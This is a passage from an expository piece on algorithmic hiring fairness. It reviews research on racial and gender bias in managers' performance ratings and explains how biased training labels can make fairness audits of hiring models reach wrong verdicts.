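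Building the rubric took repeated meetings with admissions officers, observation of their committee and manual checks of the language models' scores. Smaller employers may find this too expensive, although arguing over what belongs in the rubric could be useful in itself. Leaving out group membership also rules out uses that some people would defend, such as affirmative action.

### Doing without a model

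Sometimes an employer can find no adequate target. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan argue in *Classification* that the right response then "may be to suspend the use of supervised learning", meaning the training of models on labelled examples. They are answering critics who say that equalized odds is worthless when the target reflects past injustice. They accept this criticism but add that it applies equally to training a model on that target, so choosing another metric does not solve the problem. Jacobs and Wallach similarly argue that people should not use a measure in a setting where doing so would compromise values they want to uphold.

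An employer could reply that if it drops the model, recruiters will read the applications instead, and they may share the managers' prejudices, as Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment with callbacks suggests. Hiring may also have been biased at the French supermarket chain, where the head office and chief cashiers chose the new cashiers. The minority cashiers they hired outperformed the others under unbiased managers. Glover and colleagues take this as a sign that the chain had set a higher bar for minority applicants, perhaps because biased managers made such workers seem less productive.

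A model is also easier to test than a recruiter. An auditor can run a correspondence test on a model with thousands of applications, whereas a recruiter would soon notice. Human selection can still be measured, since employers can calculate selection rates for recruiters as well as models, and researchers have sent employers matched applications for decades. Recruiters also differ from one another, so an applicant whom one treats unfairly may do better with the next. If many companies use one vendor's models, all of them can reject the same person.

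Without supervised learning, the call centre could still avoid relying on recruiters' impressions by scoring applications on a short rubric, with weights fixed in advance and a stated reason for each. This requires no ratings, so the managers' prejudice can't enter through the labels. The weights may reflect the prejudices of the people who choose them, as the rules at St George's did, but outsiders could at least read the weights and object. However, the company could not find out whether its rubric picks good workers without a performance record it trusts.

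## How much of the gap in performance ratings is bias

A company can trust its ratings only if its managers judge equal work equally, and a gap in average ratings doesn't settle whether they do. Each rating is true performance plus an error (Y = Y* + B), so the gap between two groups has two parts:

gap in average ratings = gap in average true performance + gap in average error

Only the last part is target variable bias. The company's records show only the total gap in ratings, and a gap of any size is compatible with any amount of bias. If women at the call centre did slightly better work than men and managers rated them slightly too low, the average ratings of the two groups could be identical. To find the bias, a researcher needs more than one set of ratings, such as a second record of the same people's work or an experiment that holds the work fixed.

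### What an effect size means for a label

Researchers usually report these gaps in standard deviations, which lets them combine studies that used different rating scales. The measure is called d:

d = (average of group a − average of group b) / standard deviation within the groups

If ratings within each group have a standard deviation of 0.7 points, and white workers average 0.19 points more than Black workers, then d is 0.27. By convention, psychologists call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. These terms can mislead a developer who turns ratings into labels, because a small shift in a group's average has a large proportional effect on the share of its workers who clear a high cut-off. The table assumes ratings follow a bell curve and uses gap sizes from the studies below.

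| Gap (d) | Good labels in the lower-rated group, if the other group has 50% | Good labels in the lower-rated group, if the other group has 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 48% | 9% |
| 0.22 | 41% | 7% |
| 0.27 | 39% | 6% |
| 0.37 | 36% | 5% |

With a gap of 0.27, the lower-rated group gets good labels at 0.79 times the other group's rate under the lenient cut-off and at 0.6 times that rate under the strict one.

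The share of the gap that is bias can determine whether a model goes wrong. Suppose half of the white workers do the job well. Managers would then have marked down about 21% of the Black workers who do the job well if the whole gap of 0.27 were bias, and about 12% if half of it were. In the workforce of strong and middling candidates, the model began rejecting middling women once managers marked down more than one in six good women (about 17%), a threshold between those two figures.

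### Do raters favour their own race?

Kraiger and Ford (1985), in *A Meta-Analysis of Ratee Race Effects in Performance Ratings*, pooled 74 studies in which white raters had judged 17,159 people and 14 studies in which Black raters had judged 2,428. They reported each gap as a correlation, r, between a worker's race and rating, with a positive number meaning higher ratings for white workers. The average was 0.183 for white raters and −0.220 for Black raters. When a sample has equal numbers of Black and white workers, a correlation converts to an effect size by the formula

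d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

On that basis, white raters put white workers 0.37 standard deviations ahead, and Black raters put Black workers 0.45 ahead.

If both sets of raters judged comparable workers, true performance alone can't explain this, because it would push both gaps in the same direction. The distance between the two gaps, 0.82 standard deviations, would then be the combined bias of the two sets of raters. But the figures aren't enough to determine how much of it belongs to each set. If both were equally biased, Black and white workers would have performed almost equally well, with a difference of 0.04. If white raters were perfectly fair, white workers would have been 0.37 ahead, and all the bias would belong to the Black raters. The figures fit equally well if Black raters were perfectly fair and all the bias belonged to the white raters.

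The workers may not have been comparable, though. Only 14 studies had data on Black raters, and workplaces with Black supervisors at that time may have differed from others in many ways. Kraiger and Ford also corrected the correlations for statistical distortions, which usually makes a gap larger than in the raw ratings a model would learn from. Most importantly, every rating is more than forty years old.

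Research has found that race effects on ratings were more likely in real workplaces than in laboratories when Black workers made up a small share of the workforce. This fits the idea that prejudice is stronger towards people who stand out, although employers with few Black workers may also have hired and trained them differently.

A larger set of records, from the US Employment Service, casts doubt on the finding about Black raters. If Black supervisors had overrated Black workers by several tenths of a standard deviation, their ratings should have made an employment test look biased against those workers, unless something else offset the effect. Rotundo and Sackett found no sign of such bias in the records.

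In a follow-up, *The Relation of Job Knowledge, Job Performance, and Supervisory Ratings*, Kraiger and Ford (1990) asked whether a rating means the same thing for workers of each race. They combined 25 studies comparing supervisors' ratings with more objective measures. Ratings followed work performance more closely for Black workers than for white workers. They also followed job knowledge more closely for Black workers, but the difference was smaller. One possible reason is that supervisors judged Black workers mainly on output but let other things, such as friendship, influence white workers' ratings.

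This method can detect that kind of unequal treatment but not a flat penalty. If a manager takes 0.3 points off every Black worker's rating, the correlation between ratings and output among Black workers stays the same. The 1990 result therefore neither confirms nor refutes the gaps that Kraiger and Ford found in 1985.

### Ratings compared with counts and tests

Defenders of ratings rely on comparisons with objective records. *Study of Race Effects in Objective Indices and Subjective Evaluations of Performance* (Ford, Kraiger and Schechtman, 1986) compared the two in 53 samples. Each sample had at least one objective and one subjective measure for the same Black and white employees, so differences in who worked where could not explain a difference between the measures.

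The average gaps in ratings and objective measures were fairly small and very similar. However, the objective measures included cognitive test scores as well as records of performance and absence, and the gap was much larger on the tests. The gap in ratings was smaller than the gap on tests but larger than the gap in comparable performance records. Averaging tests and records together can hide these differences. For example, gaps of 0.5 on tests and 0.1 on output average 0.3, which would match a gap of 0.3 in ratings. Cognitive tests don't measure work performance, so the comparison with performance records is more relevant, and it is consistent with some bias in the ratings.

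*Ethnic group differences in measures of job performance* (Roth, Huffcutt and Bobko, 2003) used much more data and compared narrower categories. Its results were more favourable to the managers. Gaps between Black and white workers on objective measures of work quality, work quantity and absenteeism were very similar to the gaps in ratings, or somewhat larger. The gaps were larger still on tests of job knowledge and on work samples, in which people carry out a standard task from the job. Gaps between Hispanic and white workers were generally smaller.

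This is the best evidence that managers' perceptions don't account for the whole gap. It is weaker evidence that the ratings are accurate, because counts leave out parts of the job and biased managers can lower the output of the workers they are biased against.

A smaller gap in ratings than in work samples doesn't show that managers were lenient either. Random error widens the spread of ratings, which makes any gap smaller when measured in standard deviations. If ratings have a reliability of 0.52, an underlying gap of 0.37 shows up as 0.27 (0.37 multiplied by the square root of 0.52). A carefully run work sample contains less random error, so it could show a larger gap even if prejudice had lowered some of the managers' ratings.

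*A reexamination of Black-White mean differences in work performance* (McKay and McDaniel, 2006) was the largest such analysis up to that time and found an overall gap of 0.27 in favour of white workers. The gap depended most on the kind of performance and how heavily it relied on cognitive ability. A general dislike of Black workers wouldn't obviously produce that pattern, since a hostile manager could mark people down for teamwork as easily as for problem-solving. Unequal schooling or a stereotype about intelligence could produce it.

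The gap was also larger in unpublished data, so a review of published studies alone would have understated it. Scales with several items showed larger gaps too, perhaps because averaging several answers removes some of the random error. None of these patterns shows how much of the 0.27 gap reflects actual performance and how much reflects bias. The figure is the difference in recorded performance, and quoting it as an estimate of bias assumes that the two groups performed equally well.

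### The same work on two rating scales

A home-services platform in the US and Canada had customers rate workers from one to five stars, and used the ratings in calculating pay. It then switched to a thumbs up or thumbs down without announcing the change, which created a natural experiment. Tristan Botelho, Sora Jun, Demetrius Humes and Katherine DeCelles studied the effect in a 2025 *Nature* paper, and summarise that paper in *A Simple Way to Reduce Racial Discrimination in Online Ratings*.

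*Thumbs Up*, an article from Rice Business, where Jun worked, reports that the data covered 100,759 completed jobs and nearly 70,000 ratings. Under the star system, white workers averaged 4.79 and non-white workers 4.72. White workers were nearly 4 percentage points more likely to get five stars, and non-white workers earned 91 cents for every dollar white workers earned. After the switch to thumbs up or down, the rating gap disappeared, as did the income gap for new workers.

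The earlier gap was not necessarily due to prejudice, even though the change of scale did not affect the quality of the work, because a coarser scale can also hide a real difference. Suppose 88% of white workers' jobs and 84% of non-white workers' jobs were excellent, and the rest were good. An unprejudiced customer would give five stars for excellent work and four for good work, but a thumbs up for both. The gap of 4 percentage points in five-star ratings would then disappear with the change of scale, even though no customer had been unfair.

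In the researchers' online experiments, participants rated identical work by a white or a non-white worker. This deals with much of the problem, because differences in quality can't explain the results. On a five-star scale, people who held what the researchers call modern racist beliefs, meaning a reluctance to acknowledge racial inequality, were more likely to give non-white workers low ratings. With a thumbs up or down, those beliefs made less difference.

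In another version, participants still used five stars but were told to consider only whether the work was good or bad. Among participants with stronger racist beliefs, those given this instruction rated non-white workers more favourably than those who weren't. In Erb Institute's *How One Simple Design Change Helped Eliminate Racial Bias in Customer Ratings*, DeCelles calls this the most interesting discovery. It suggests that the important change was in how people thought about the decision, rather than in the number of options.

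The results may not fully apply to managers. A customer typically sees a worker for one job, while a manager has months of evidence and may have to defend the rating. About 85% of the platform's customers gave five stars, which is more generous than most employers' ratings. The study also covered only male workers, and the researchers call for tests in ordinary workplaces.

Even so, the study bears on how the call centre should turn ratings into labels. The customers' prejudice largely affected who got the top rating. If managers behave in the same way, labels that count only a 5 as positive will contain more of their bias than labels that also count a 4. But a model trained with the lower cut-off can't learn to distinguish excellent workers from good ones.

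### Forecasts of potential and what happened next

Benson, Li and Shue (2022), in *“Potential” and the Gender Promotion Gap*, studied ratings that are predictions and can therefore be checked against later events. Their data covered 29,809 management-track employees at a large North American retail chain. Supervisors used a grid called a Nine Box to rate each person low, medium or high on past performance and on future potential. Performance meant achievements in the current job, such as meeting sales targets. Supervisors also had to judge potential, meaning what the person could contribute in future, and they typically get little guidance on how to do that.

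Women were 7.4% more likely than men to receive the top performance rating but 28% less likely to receive the top potential rating, which went to about 5% of men and 3.6% of women. If the chain trained a hiring model on the potential rating, women in the training data would have good labels at 0.72 times the men's rate. Each year the chain promoted 12.62% of men and 10.98% of women, and women's lower potential ratings accounted for about half of the difference.

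To test whether women's later performance justified their lower ratings for potential, Benson and colleagues took men and women with the same current ratings for performance and potential and compared their performance ratings 12 months later. The women's were higher, both among all employees and among those who had just been promoted. Supervisors nonetheless continued to give women lower ratings for potential.

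Promoted women can outperform promoted men on average without any discrimination, if everyone is held to the same standard but more of the women are far above it. Benson and colleagues therefore focused on borderline employees, who were promoted only because of good timing. The chain promoted more people in some years and job titles than in others, and the researchers isolated the effect of timing by using promotion rates for the same job title at other locations. Among these borderline employees, women also performed better after promotion than men, which suggests that women had to meet a higher standard.

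The obvious objection is that the later performance ratings also came from supervisors. If supervisors had been too generous about women's performance, women would seem to exceed their forecasts without doing so. The researchers give several reasons to doubt this:

- Employees never saw their ratings, so inflating them would not have raised anyone's morale.
- A high performance rating improved women's chances of promotion about as much as men's, which would be surprising if supervisors had inflated only the women's.
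- Among sales workers, for whom the chain had sales records, women sold about 6% more than men. These were different employees, so this is only indirect support.

If supervisors were instead too harsh about women's performance, the true difference would be larger than the one the researchers found.

Differences in turnover and leave do not justify women's lower potential ratings either. Women were less likely than men to leave the company, and they took only about 0.05 months more leave a year. Supervisors would have had to expect about four extra months of leave to justify the gap in potential ratings.

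Part of the gap may have come from supervisors trying to keep men from leaving. When the chain passed men over for promotion, their rate of leaving rose by 32%, compared with 12% for women with the same ratings. Employees whom the company considered likely to leave tended to get higher potential ratings the following year. *Data and Code for “Potential” and the Gender Promotion Gap* (2025) names strategic retention and stereotyping as the two mechanisms in its summary. A supervisor who exaggerates a man's potential to keep him may have no false beliefs about women, but a model trained on the ratings would learn the same error as it would from stereotyping.

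This is strong evidence of bias in one company's potential ratings, but it gives no reason to think that the same supervisors underrated women's current performance, which they rated higher than men's. The test also looked only one year ahead, so it can't rule out that supervisors were judging longer-term potential, such as who might run the company in twenty years. The potential ratings still helped predict later performance for both sexes, and Benson and colleagues estimate that ignoring them would have led the chain to promote weaker performers.

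### Bonuses and raises after a fair rating

Bias can also enter after the rating, when managers set pay, so using pay as the target instead of ratings may not avoid it. Emilio Castilla, a professor at MIT, asked managers to allocate bonuses to employees whose performance profiles were the same except for a man's or woman's name. According to the Academy of Management's *Why Putting the Merit in Meritocracy Isn't Easy*, managers gave women lower bonuses than men with the same performance when the company emphasised that it rewarded merit. Castilla thinks this emphasis gave managers a false sense of fairness and made them less likely to question their decisions.

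Castilla had also studied a large service company where one manager rated performance and another set pay. According to Quartz, women there received smaller raises than men with the same job title, manager and performance score. Ethnic minorities and employees born abroad also received less. A model trained on those raises would learn a gap that was not in the ratings, though this comparison can't show whether the ratings themselves were fair.

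### What recent company data can show

*Can gender and race dynamics in performance appraisals be disrupted?* (Bohnet, Hauser and Kristal, 2025) reports that managers at a multinational financial services company generally rated white women higher than men, and people of colour lower than white employees. The company had no objective record of performance to compare with the ratings. Bohnet says in the Harvard Gazette's *Why self-appraisals may not be best way to judge job performance* that the data therefore can't prove bias, although she thinks it unlikely that people of colour really performed worse.

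The researchers were able to test one possible cause. Employees rated themselves first, and managers normally saw those self-ratings before rating them. Women rated themselves lower than men did, and women of colour rated themselves lowest of all. Managers then lowered almost everyone's rating, but they lowered women's ratings less than men's and lowered the ratings of people of colour more than white people's.

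Suppose a woman rates herself 7 out of 10 and an equally good man rates himself 9. If the manager takes 1 point off her rating and 2 off his, the company records a 6 and a 7. The label understates the woman's performance relative to the man's, even though the manager adjusted the scores in her favour.

One year, a technical fault prevented managers from seeing the self-ratings. Their own ratings then followed the self-ratings less closely, but the gaps between groups did not change. Managers appear to have relied on the previous year's ratings instead, so the unchanged gaps do not rule out an effect of self-ratings. New employees had no previous ratings for managers to rely on, and among them women of colour received ratings similar to those of white women and men. Bohnet and colleagues describe this evidence as only suggestive.

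At a wholesale company headquartered in Europe, the differences between men's and women's ratings were small or negligible. Kordsmeyer, Godehardt and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Differences in Performance and Development Potential and Resulting Impacts on Promotions*, analysed 2021 ratings of 20,199 employees in more than 30 countries. On a four-point performance scale, men averaged 2.42 and women 2.40, a gap of 0.05 standard deviations. On a three-point scale for potential, men averaged 1.65 and women 1.50, a gap of 0.22 standard deviations.

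Neither gap was statistically significant once the researchers allowed for differences between the company's 43 subcompanies. This suggests that men more often worked in subcompanies that gave everyone higher ratings. For example, suppose two subcompanies of equal size each give men and women the same average rating, 1.7 in the first and 1.4 in the second. If men make up 70% of the staff in the first and 30% in the second, men will average 1.61 across the two and women 1.49.

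More of the strict subcompany's employees are women, and if its employees are just as good as those elsewhere, their ratings are too low. A model trained on the combined ratings could still learn the resulting gap between men and women, even though no manager treated them differently. Comparing each rating with the subcompany's average would remove the effect of strictness, but it would also remove any real difference in quality between the subcompanies.

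Male managers rated men's potential 0.15 points higher than women's, compared with 0.09 points for female managers. This resembles the comparison between white and Black raters and has the same weakness, because the managers didn't rate the same people. Men were more likely than women to work under a male manager. The interaction between the manager's and the employee's gender was also tiny by the usual standards.

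Kordsmeyer and colleagues conclude that small gender biases persist, but comparing managers' ratings can't separate bias from performance. Over the following months, the company promoted 4.38% of the men and 3.78% of the women, and the difference was no longer significant among people with the same ratings. Because promotions depend partly on the ratings, this shows that the company used the ratings in the same way for both sexes, but it doesn't confirm that the ratings were accurate.

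The small gap in performance is typical. Kordsmeyer and colleagues cite a 2015 meta-analysis by Joshi and others that covered 93 samples and 95,882 people and found a gap of 0.04 in favour of men. An average this close to zero makes a large, uniform penalty for women unlikely unless women perform considerably better than men at the same jobs. That can happen if employers set a higher bar for hiring or promoting women, as the retail chain seems to have done. Opposite errors in different companies can also cancel out in the average, but a model learns from the ratings of only one or a few companies.

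At both companies with data on potential, women were rated worse relative to men on potential than on performance. Only the retailer's data show that the potential ratings were wrong as forecasts, but an employer that can use either rating as the target has good reason to prefer performance.

### Reviews that AI drafts or scores

Some managers now use language models to help write performance reviews. In October 2026, TechRadar's *Your boss might be using AI to write your performance review* reported that 33% of 1,000 managers surveyed by Headway had used AI to write feedback or prepare a performance review. In a similar survey a year earlier, 41% had used it to draft or revise a performance review. The questions differed, so the apparent fall may not be real.

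The effect on a hiring model depends on whether the AI helps choose the rating. If a manager chooses a rating of 3 and a language model only writes the explanation, the target variable stays the same. If the language model reads the manager's notes and suggests the 3, its own tendencies become part of the label.

Most of the relevant tests concern job applicants. *Auditing large language models*, by Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, reports a correspondence experiment in which language models rated job candidates and slightly favoured women and non-white candidates. The researchers suspect that this comes from the later stages of training, when developers try to correct bias.

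VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes a large randomised experiment in which five leading language models also favoured women but disadvantaged Black men compared with equally qualified applicants. A tendency found in one study may therefore not hold for another model or set of documents.

Castilla has run a test closer to performance reviews, using a thousand AI agents. In the Bilanz commentary *KI bei Lohnentscheiden* (2026), the management consultant Katja Unkel discusses this test and warns that AI can disadvantage women and Black people when it recommends bonuses and pay. The two hiring experiments found the opposite for women, so an employer can't assume that a model that favours women when it reads their applications will also favour them when it reviews their work.

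Correspondence tests also can't detect prejudice already in a manager's notes. If a manager describes a woman as abrasive and an equally blunt man as direct, a language model that treats men and women identically will still give her a lower score based on those notes. It would pass the test and reproduce the manager's prejudice, much like the admissions models that read redacted applications.

A language model's bias may also be harder to notice than a manager's. If all the managers use the same model to suggest scores, its bias will appear in everyone's ratings, so comparing managers will not reveal it.

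## Whether audits on biased labels reach wrong verdicts in real data

Biased labels don't always mislead an auditor. In the worked examples, the result depended on the metric and on which people the managers marked down. A researcher can check what happens in practice by scoring the same model against the biased labels and then against better labels for the same people. Better labels are hard to get, so in the COMPAS reanalysis the researchers had to assume how many reoffenders the records missed, and in the admissions experiment a different group of researchers added the bias themselves.

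### Early simulations

In *Unlocking Fairness*, Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) objected to an inconsistency in research on fair models. Researchers cited biased labels as a reason to build such models, then measured the models' accuracy against the same labels. Fairer models usually seem less accurate when measured this way.

To test this, the researchers needed data with both biased and unbiased labels. They invented some records and also added bias to the COMPAS records, treating the recorded reoffending as the truth. They trained several models on the biased labels and required some of the models to keep the groups' selection rates close together. The models with more equal selection rates were sometimes less accurate than an ordinary model when tested against the biased labels, but more accurate when tested against the unbiased ones. This advantage grew as the researchers added more bias.

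The result depends on assuming that the groups truly perform equally well. When Wick and colleagues used COMPAS records in which the groups differed, equalising selection rates improved accuracy on the unbiased labels only if the added bias was large enough. With less bias, it made the models less accurate. Favier, Calders and colleagues later explained these results mathematically in *How to Be Fair?* (2023), and found situations where minimising a fairness measure does not produce the fairest outcome.

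NeurIPS (2019), which published the original paper, recorded that its reviewers liked the ideas but found the experiments lacking. Wick and colleagues also left open how biased labels affect metrics that depend on error rates, such as equal opportunity and equalized odds.

### Callbacks for younger and older applicants

In *The Illusion of Fairness*, Sariola, Button and colleagues studied error rates using real employers' decisions. Their data came from a correspondence study of age discrimination by Neumark, Burn and Button (2019), who sent 40,208 fictitious résumés to 13,371 job openings in 11 US cities. The jobs were in retail sales, administration, cleaning and security. The résumés sent to each opening showed comparable skill and experience, but the applicants were about 30, 50 or 65 years old.

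Sariola and colleagues combined the two older groups. Employers called back 19% of younger applicants (2,505 of 13,401) and 14% of older ones (3,587 of 25,532). The researchers made the résumés comparable apart from age, so the gap is strong evidence of age discrimination. An auditor at the call centre, by contrast, has to assume that men and women are equally qualified.

They trained two kinds of model to predict callbacks: a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and a neural network. The inputs included the applicant's age group, according to a longer version of the paper (Sariola, Button and colleagues, 2025). Each model selected the 16% of applicants with the highest scores, to match the overall callback rate. The researchers then subtracted older applicants' false positive rate from that of younger applicants. A positive gap means that, among people labelled as not deserving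 a callback, the model selects younger applicants at a higher rate.

To get better labels, they changed some of the employers' decisions:

1. Train a random forest to predict callbacks from the résumé and the age group.
2. Make two predictions for each applicant, one as a younger person and one as an older person, leaving everything else the same. The difference estimates how much being young helps that applicant.
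3. Among the younger applicants with a callback, find the one whom youth helps most, and change the label to no callback.
4. Choose an older applicant without a callback, and change the label to a callback.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the two groups have the same callback rate.

Step 4 should pick the older applicants whom employers most likely rejected for their age, those with the largest difference in step 2. The published pseudocode instead picks those with the smallest difference. If the researchers' software does the same, it gave callbacks to the older applicants whose age had hurt them least.

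The researchers used these repaired labels to test a common remedy, which equalises callback rates in the training data by randomly deleting older applicants who got no callback. Without the remedy, the random forest had a gap of 3.8 percentage points in favour of younger applicants on the original labels. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, for models trained with the remedy.

| Models trained with equalised callback rates | On the original labels | On the repaired labels |
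|---|---|---|
| Random forest | −3.1 | 4.2 |
| Random forest, discrimination doubled | −3.8 | 13.3 |
| Random forest, more Spanish speakers among the young | −8 | 14.5 |
| Neural network, more Spanish speakers among the young | −11 | 27 |

In every row, an auditor would conclude that the model favoured older applicants when using the original labels, and the opposite when using the repaired labels. With the main data, the neural network's gap on the repaired labels was 9.5 points.

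The reversal follows the pattern of the call centre example, where managers marked down women at random and the model looked too generous to women. Repairing the labels turns some of the older applicants' false positives into correct selections and some of the younger applicants' correct selections into false positives.

For the second row, the researchers removed older applicants with callbacks until the difference in callback rates was about 10 points. For the last two rows, they dropped résumés until 90% of younger applicants and 10% of older ones listed Spanish, a skill that employers favoured. This imitates ordinary hiring records, where a useful skill may be more common in one group. But if Spanish helps people do the job, the younger applicants in this version deserve more callbacks. Equalising callback rates would then wrongly take some of those callbacks away, so the largest gaps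 in the table are the weakest evidence.

The main figures also call for caution because they are larger than the described repair should produce. The two groups have 2,505 and 3,587 callbacks, and their callback rates become equal after about 408 label changes in each group, together 2% of all labels. If the model had selected everyone whose label changed, the 408 younger people would add at most 3.6 points to their group's false positive rate (408 of 11,304), and the 408 older people would take at most 1.9 points off theirs (408 of 21,537). The gap could then move by no more than 5.5 points if the model's selections stayed the same, but the reported change is 7.3. For the doubled version, the limit is about 11 points and the reported change is 17. The published method does not explain these differences.

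Training on repaired labels as well reduced the random forest's gap to 1.7 points, 60% lower than with equalised callback rates. In the doubled version, the gap was 4.9 points. However, the same procedure produced both the training and test labels, so this comparison favours the repair. The models also predicted callbacks poorly, with an AUC of 0.576 for the random forest and 0.59 for the neural network, where 0.5 is guessing. The published version gives their accuracy as about 78%, but rejecting everyone would be right 84% of the time. Its gap figures match those in the 2025 version.

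The experiment shows how an audit can get the direction of discrimination wrong, but not how often this happens with performance ratings. Its labels are callbacks, which are quick decisions about strangers, whereas a rating usually follows months of work. The applicants were fictitious, so no one can know which of them would have done the job well. The repaired labels are a model's estimate of what employers would have decided without regard to age.

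### Guesses checked against exam results

The dataset in *Real-life performance of fairness interventions* (Lenders and Calders, 2023) has real outcomes to compare with people's judgments. It contains the student records that Adriaensen and colleagues used to test their correction, covering 428 girls and 428 boys, with each student's result on an exam. As Lenders and Calders (2022) point out in *A New Benchmarking Dataset for Fair ML*, every student had the chance to take the exam, whereas rejected job applicants never get to show how they would have performed.

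*Targeted Approaches Against Discrimination* (Lenders, 2024) describes how the biased labels were collected. Participants saw eight students at a time, each with a male or female name and a few facts such as study time and alcohol consumption. They ranked the eight and predicted each one's grade. Some participants had first seen material suggesting that boys do worse at school, such as two boys with low grades and a girl with a high one. In a pilot study, people saw the same profiles under a boy's or a girl's name, and for some profiles they predicted lower grades when the name was a boy's.

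The researchers made the biased labels from the real exam results. In each set, they labelled the two lowest-ranked students as failing and the two highest-ranked as passing. The other four kept their real results, so the participants' judgments affected only half the labels.

| | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the exam | 84% | 81% |
| Labelled as passing | 76% | 58% |
| Labelled as failing, among those who passed | 15% | 30% |
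| Labelled as passing, among those who failed | 25% | 9% |

These labels mark down 30% of the boys who passed, just as the managers in the call centre examples marked down 30% of the good women. But the labels also mark down some girls and overrate others who had failed. The participants' guesses of the grades contained both kinds of error too, so real judges may underrate some people while overrating others. Equal opportunity is reliable only if nobody overrates poor performers.

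The errors were also systematic, as participants tended to assume that students who studied little or drank heavily would fail. Among the heaviest drinkers, they wrongly labelled 37% of the girls and 34% of the boys as failing. They were therefore no harsher on boys in that group, but about three-quarters of its members were boys. Some of the overall gap thus came from overreacting to drinking, and a correspondence test that only swapped names would not detect that part.

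Lenders and Calders then trained models on the biased labels using four fairness methods and scored them against the exam results. Two of the methods changed labels before training:

- Massaging changes the labels of borderline people until both groups have the same share of good ones.
- Situation testing compares each person with similar people in both groups, and changes labels that look discriminatory.

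The other two, called reduction and meta fair learning, left the labels alone and pushed the model towards equal selection rates during training.

Massaging and reduction looked good on the biased labels. On the exam results, they narrowed the gap between the shares of boys and girls whom the model predicted to pass, but they were poor at identifying which students had passed. Lenders calls this "window dressing". The thesis says that both methods reduced accuracy compared with no intervention, but it also describes the untreated model as the least accurate, so it is unclear whether they made the predictions less accurate. Meta fair learning had acceptable accuracy but left a fairly large gap. Situation testing performed best, especially with logistic regression, a simple type of model.

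A developer with only the biased labels would have had little reason to prefer situation testing to massaging. This warning is more useful than the ranking of the methods, which comes from one small dataset and changed with the type of model. The participants also had much less information than managers do, since they saw a few facts about each student and none of the student's work.

### When more data seems to help

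An auditor who finds a gap between groups often recommends collecting more data on the one with worse results. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, 2022) tested what happens if the new labels are biased too. The study used 1,471 tweets, each marked offensive or not by about ten online workers. Such workers often mistake harmless tweets in African American English for offensive ones.

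For each tweet, Li and colleagues kept only the label from the most biased worker, which they described as a worst case. For the better labels, they used majority votes from an earlier project that had told workers to judge context rather than particular words.

On the biased labels, the model seemed less accurate for tweets that were not in African American English, and the gap shrank towards zero as the model received more training data. On the better labels, the model was less accurate for tweets in African American English, and the gap grew with more data. An auditor who saw only the biased labels would have directed help to the wrong group and concluded that the help was working.

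Li and colleagues found a similar reversal in census records of income. To make the better labels, they randomly relabelled some low-earning women as high earners until equal shares of men and women had that label, so this half of the study is a simulation. In the half that used tweets, human labellers made the mistakes, but the researchers chose which of the labels to keep.

### Audits of hiring tests against ratings and results

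The same kind of test for managers' ratings would involve training a hiring model on real ratings, then auditing it twice, once against those ratings and once against an independent measure of the same people's work. A limited search found no such study, so the evidence on ratings is indirect.

The closest substitute is research comparing older hiring tests with both ratings and objective records. The US Employment Service used one such test, the General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB), to refer people to employers. *Differential Validity and Differential Prediction*, a chapter of a 1989 National Research Council report, examined 72 studies of the GATB, covering 6,290 Black workers and 11,923 nonminority workers. Nearly all the studies used supervisors' ratings to measure performance.

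By the Cleary test, the GATB was not biased against Black workers, because a single prediction line for everyone tended to predict higher ratings for them than they received. For a Black worker with an average score, the typical difference was 0.13 standard deviations. The committee behind the report warned that racial bias in the ratings could affect this conclusion.

Gardner and Deadrick (2008), in *Underprediction of performance for US minorities using cognitive ability measures*, compared scores on the same test with objective performance records for 972 workers at a garment manufacturer. They reached the opposite conclusion, that a common cut-off score would underpredict the performance of Black applicants. The workers and jobs also differed, so the ratings may not explain the disagreement. They based their conclusion on a stronger correlation between scores and performance for Black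 workers, but a correlation alone can't establish underprediction, which depends on where the two groups' prediction lines lie.

*Fairness in Personnel Selection*, a meta-analysis in the journal *Human Relations*, allows a more direct comparison of supervisors' ratings and objective results. White workers scored 0.464 standard deviations higher than non-white workers on cognitive tests and 0.284 higher on supervisors' ratings. On objective results they scored 0.009 lower, which is practically no difference.

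If the prediction lines have the same slope in both groups, the distance between them, in standard deviations, is

gap in measured performance − r × gap in test scores

where r is the correlation between the test and the measure of performance within each group. With r = 0.2, the line for white workers is 0.19 higher when the measure is ratings (0.284 − 0.2 × 0.464). A common line would then predict ratings that are too high for non-white workers, and the test would seem to favour them. When the measure is objective results, the white workers' line is 0.10 lower. The common line now predicts results that are too low for non-white workers, and the same test seems biased against them. These conclusions conflict for any correlation between zero and 0.61, a range that covers most hiring tests.

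This calculation assumes that the gap in test scores was the same in the studies of ratings and the studies of results. It also doesn't establish which conclusion was wrong, because objective records leave out parts of many jobs. Roth and colleagues, with much more data, found that gaps in objective measures were similar to or somewhat larger than gaps in ratings. With their figures, the conclusion might not change.

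*Effect of rater race on conclusions regarding differential prediction* (Rotundo and Sackett, 1999) compared supervisors but used ratings throughout, so it can't settle whether audits on biased labels reach wrong verdicts in real data. *Differential Prediction*, a simulation study, found that the chance of detecting rating bias by comparing supervisors of different races depends heavily on the sample size, the amount of bias and the mix of raters.

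Employers could collect the missing evidence. The older study that ATD described already had test scores, supervisors' ratings and work samples from the same jobs. The call centre could ask outside assessors to score recorded calls from a few hundred workers whose ratings it had kept out of the training data. It could then calculate each fairness metric on both the ratings and the assessors' scores to see whether the audit had reached the wrong verdict. To estimate how often audits go wrong, researchers would need the same comparison from many employers, including some with no reason to suspect their managers of bias.
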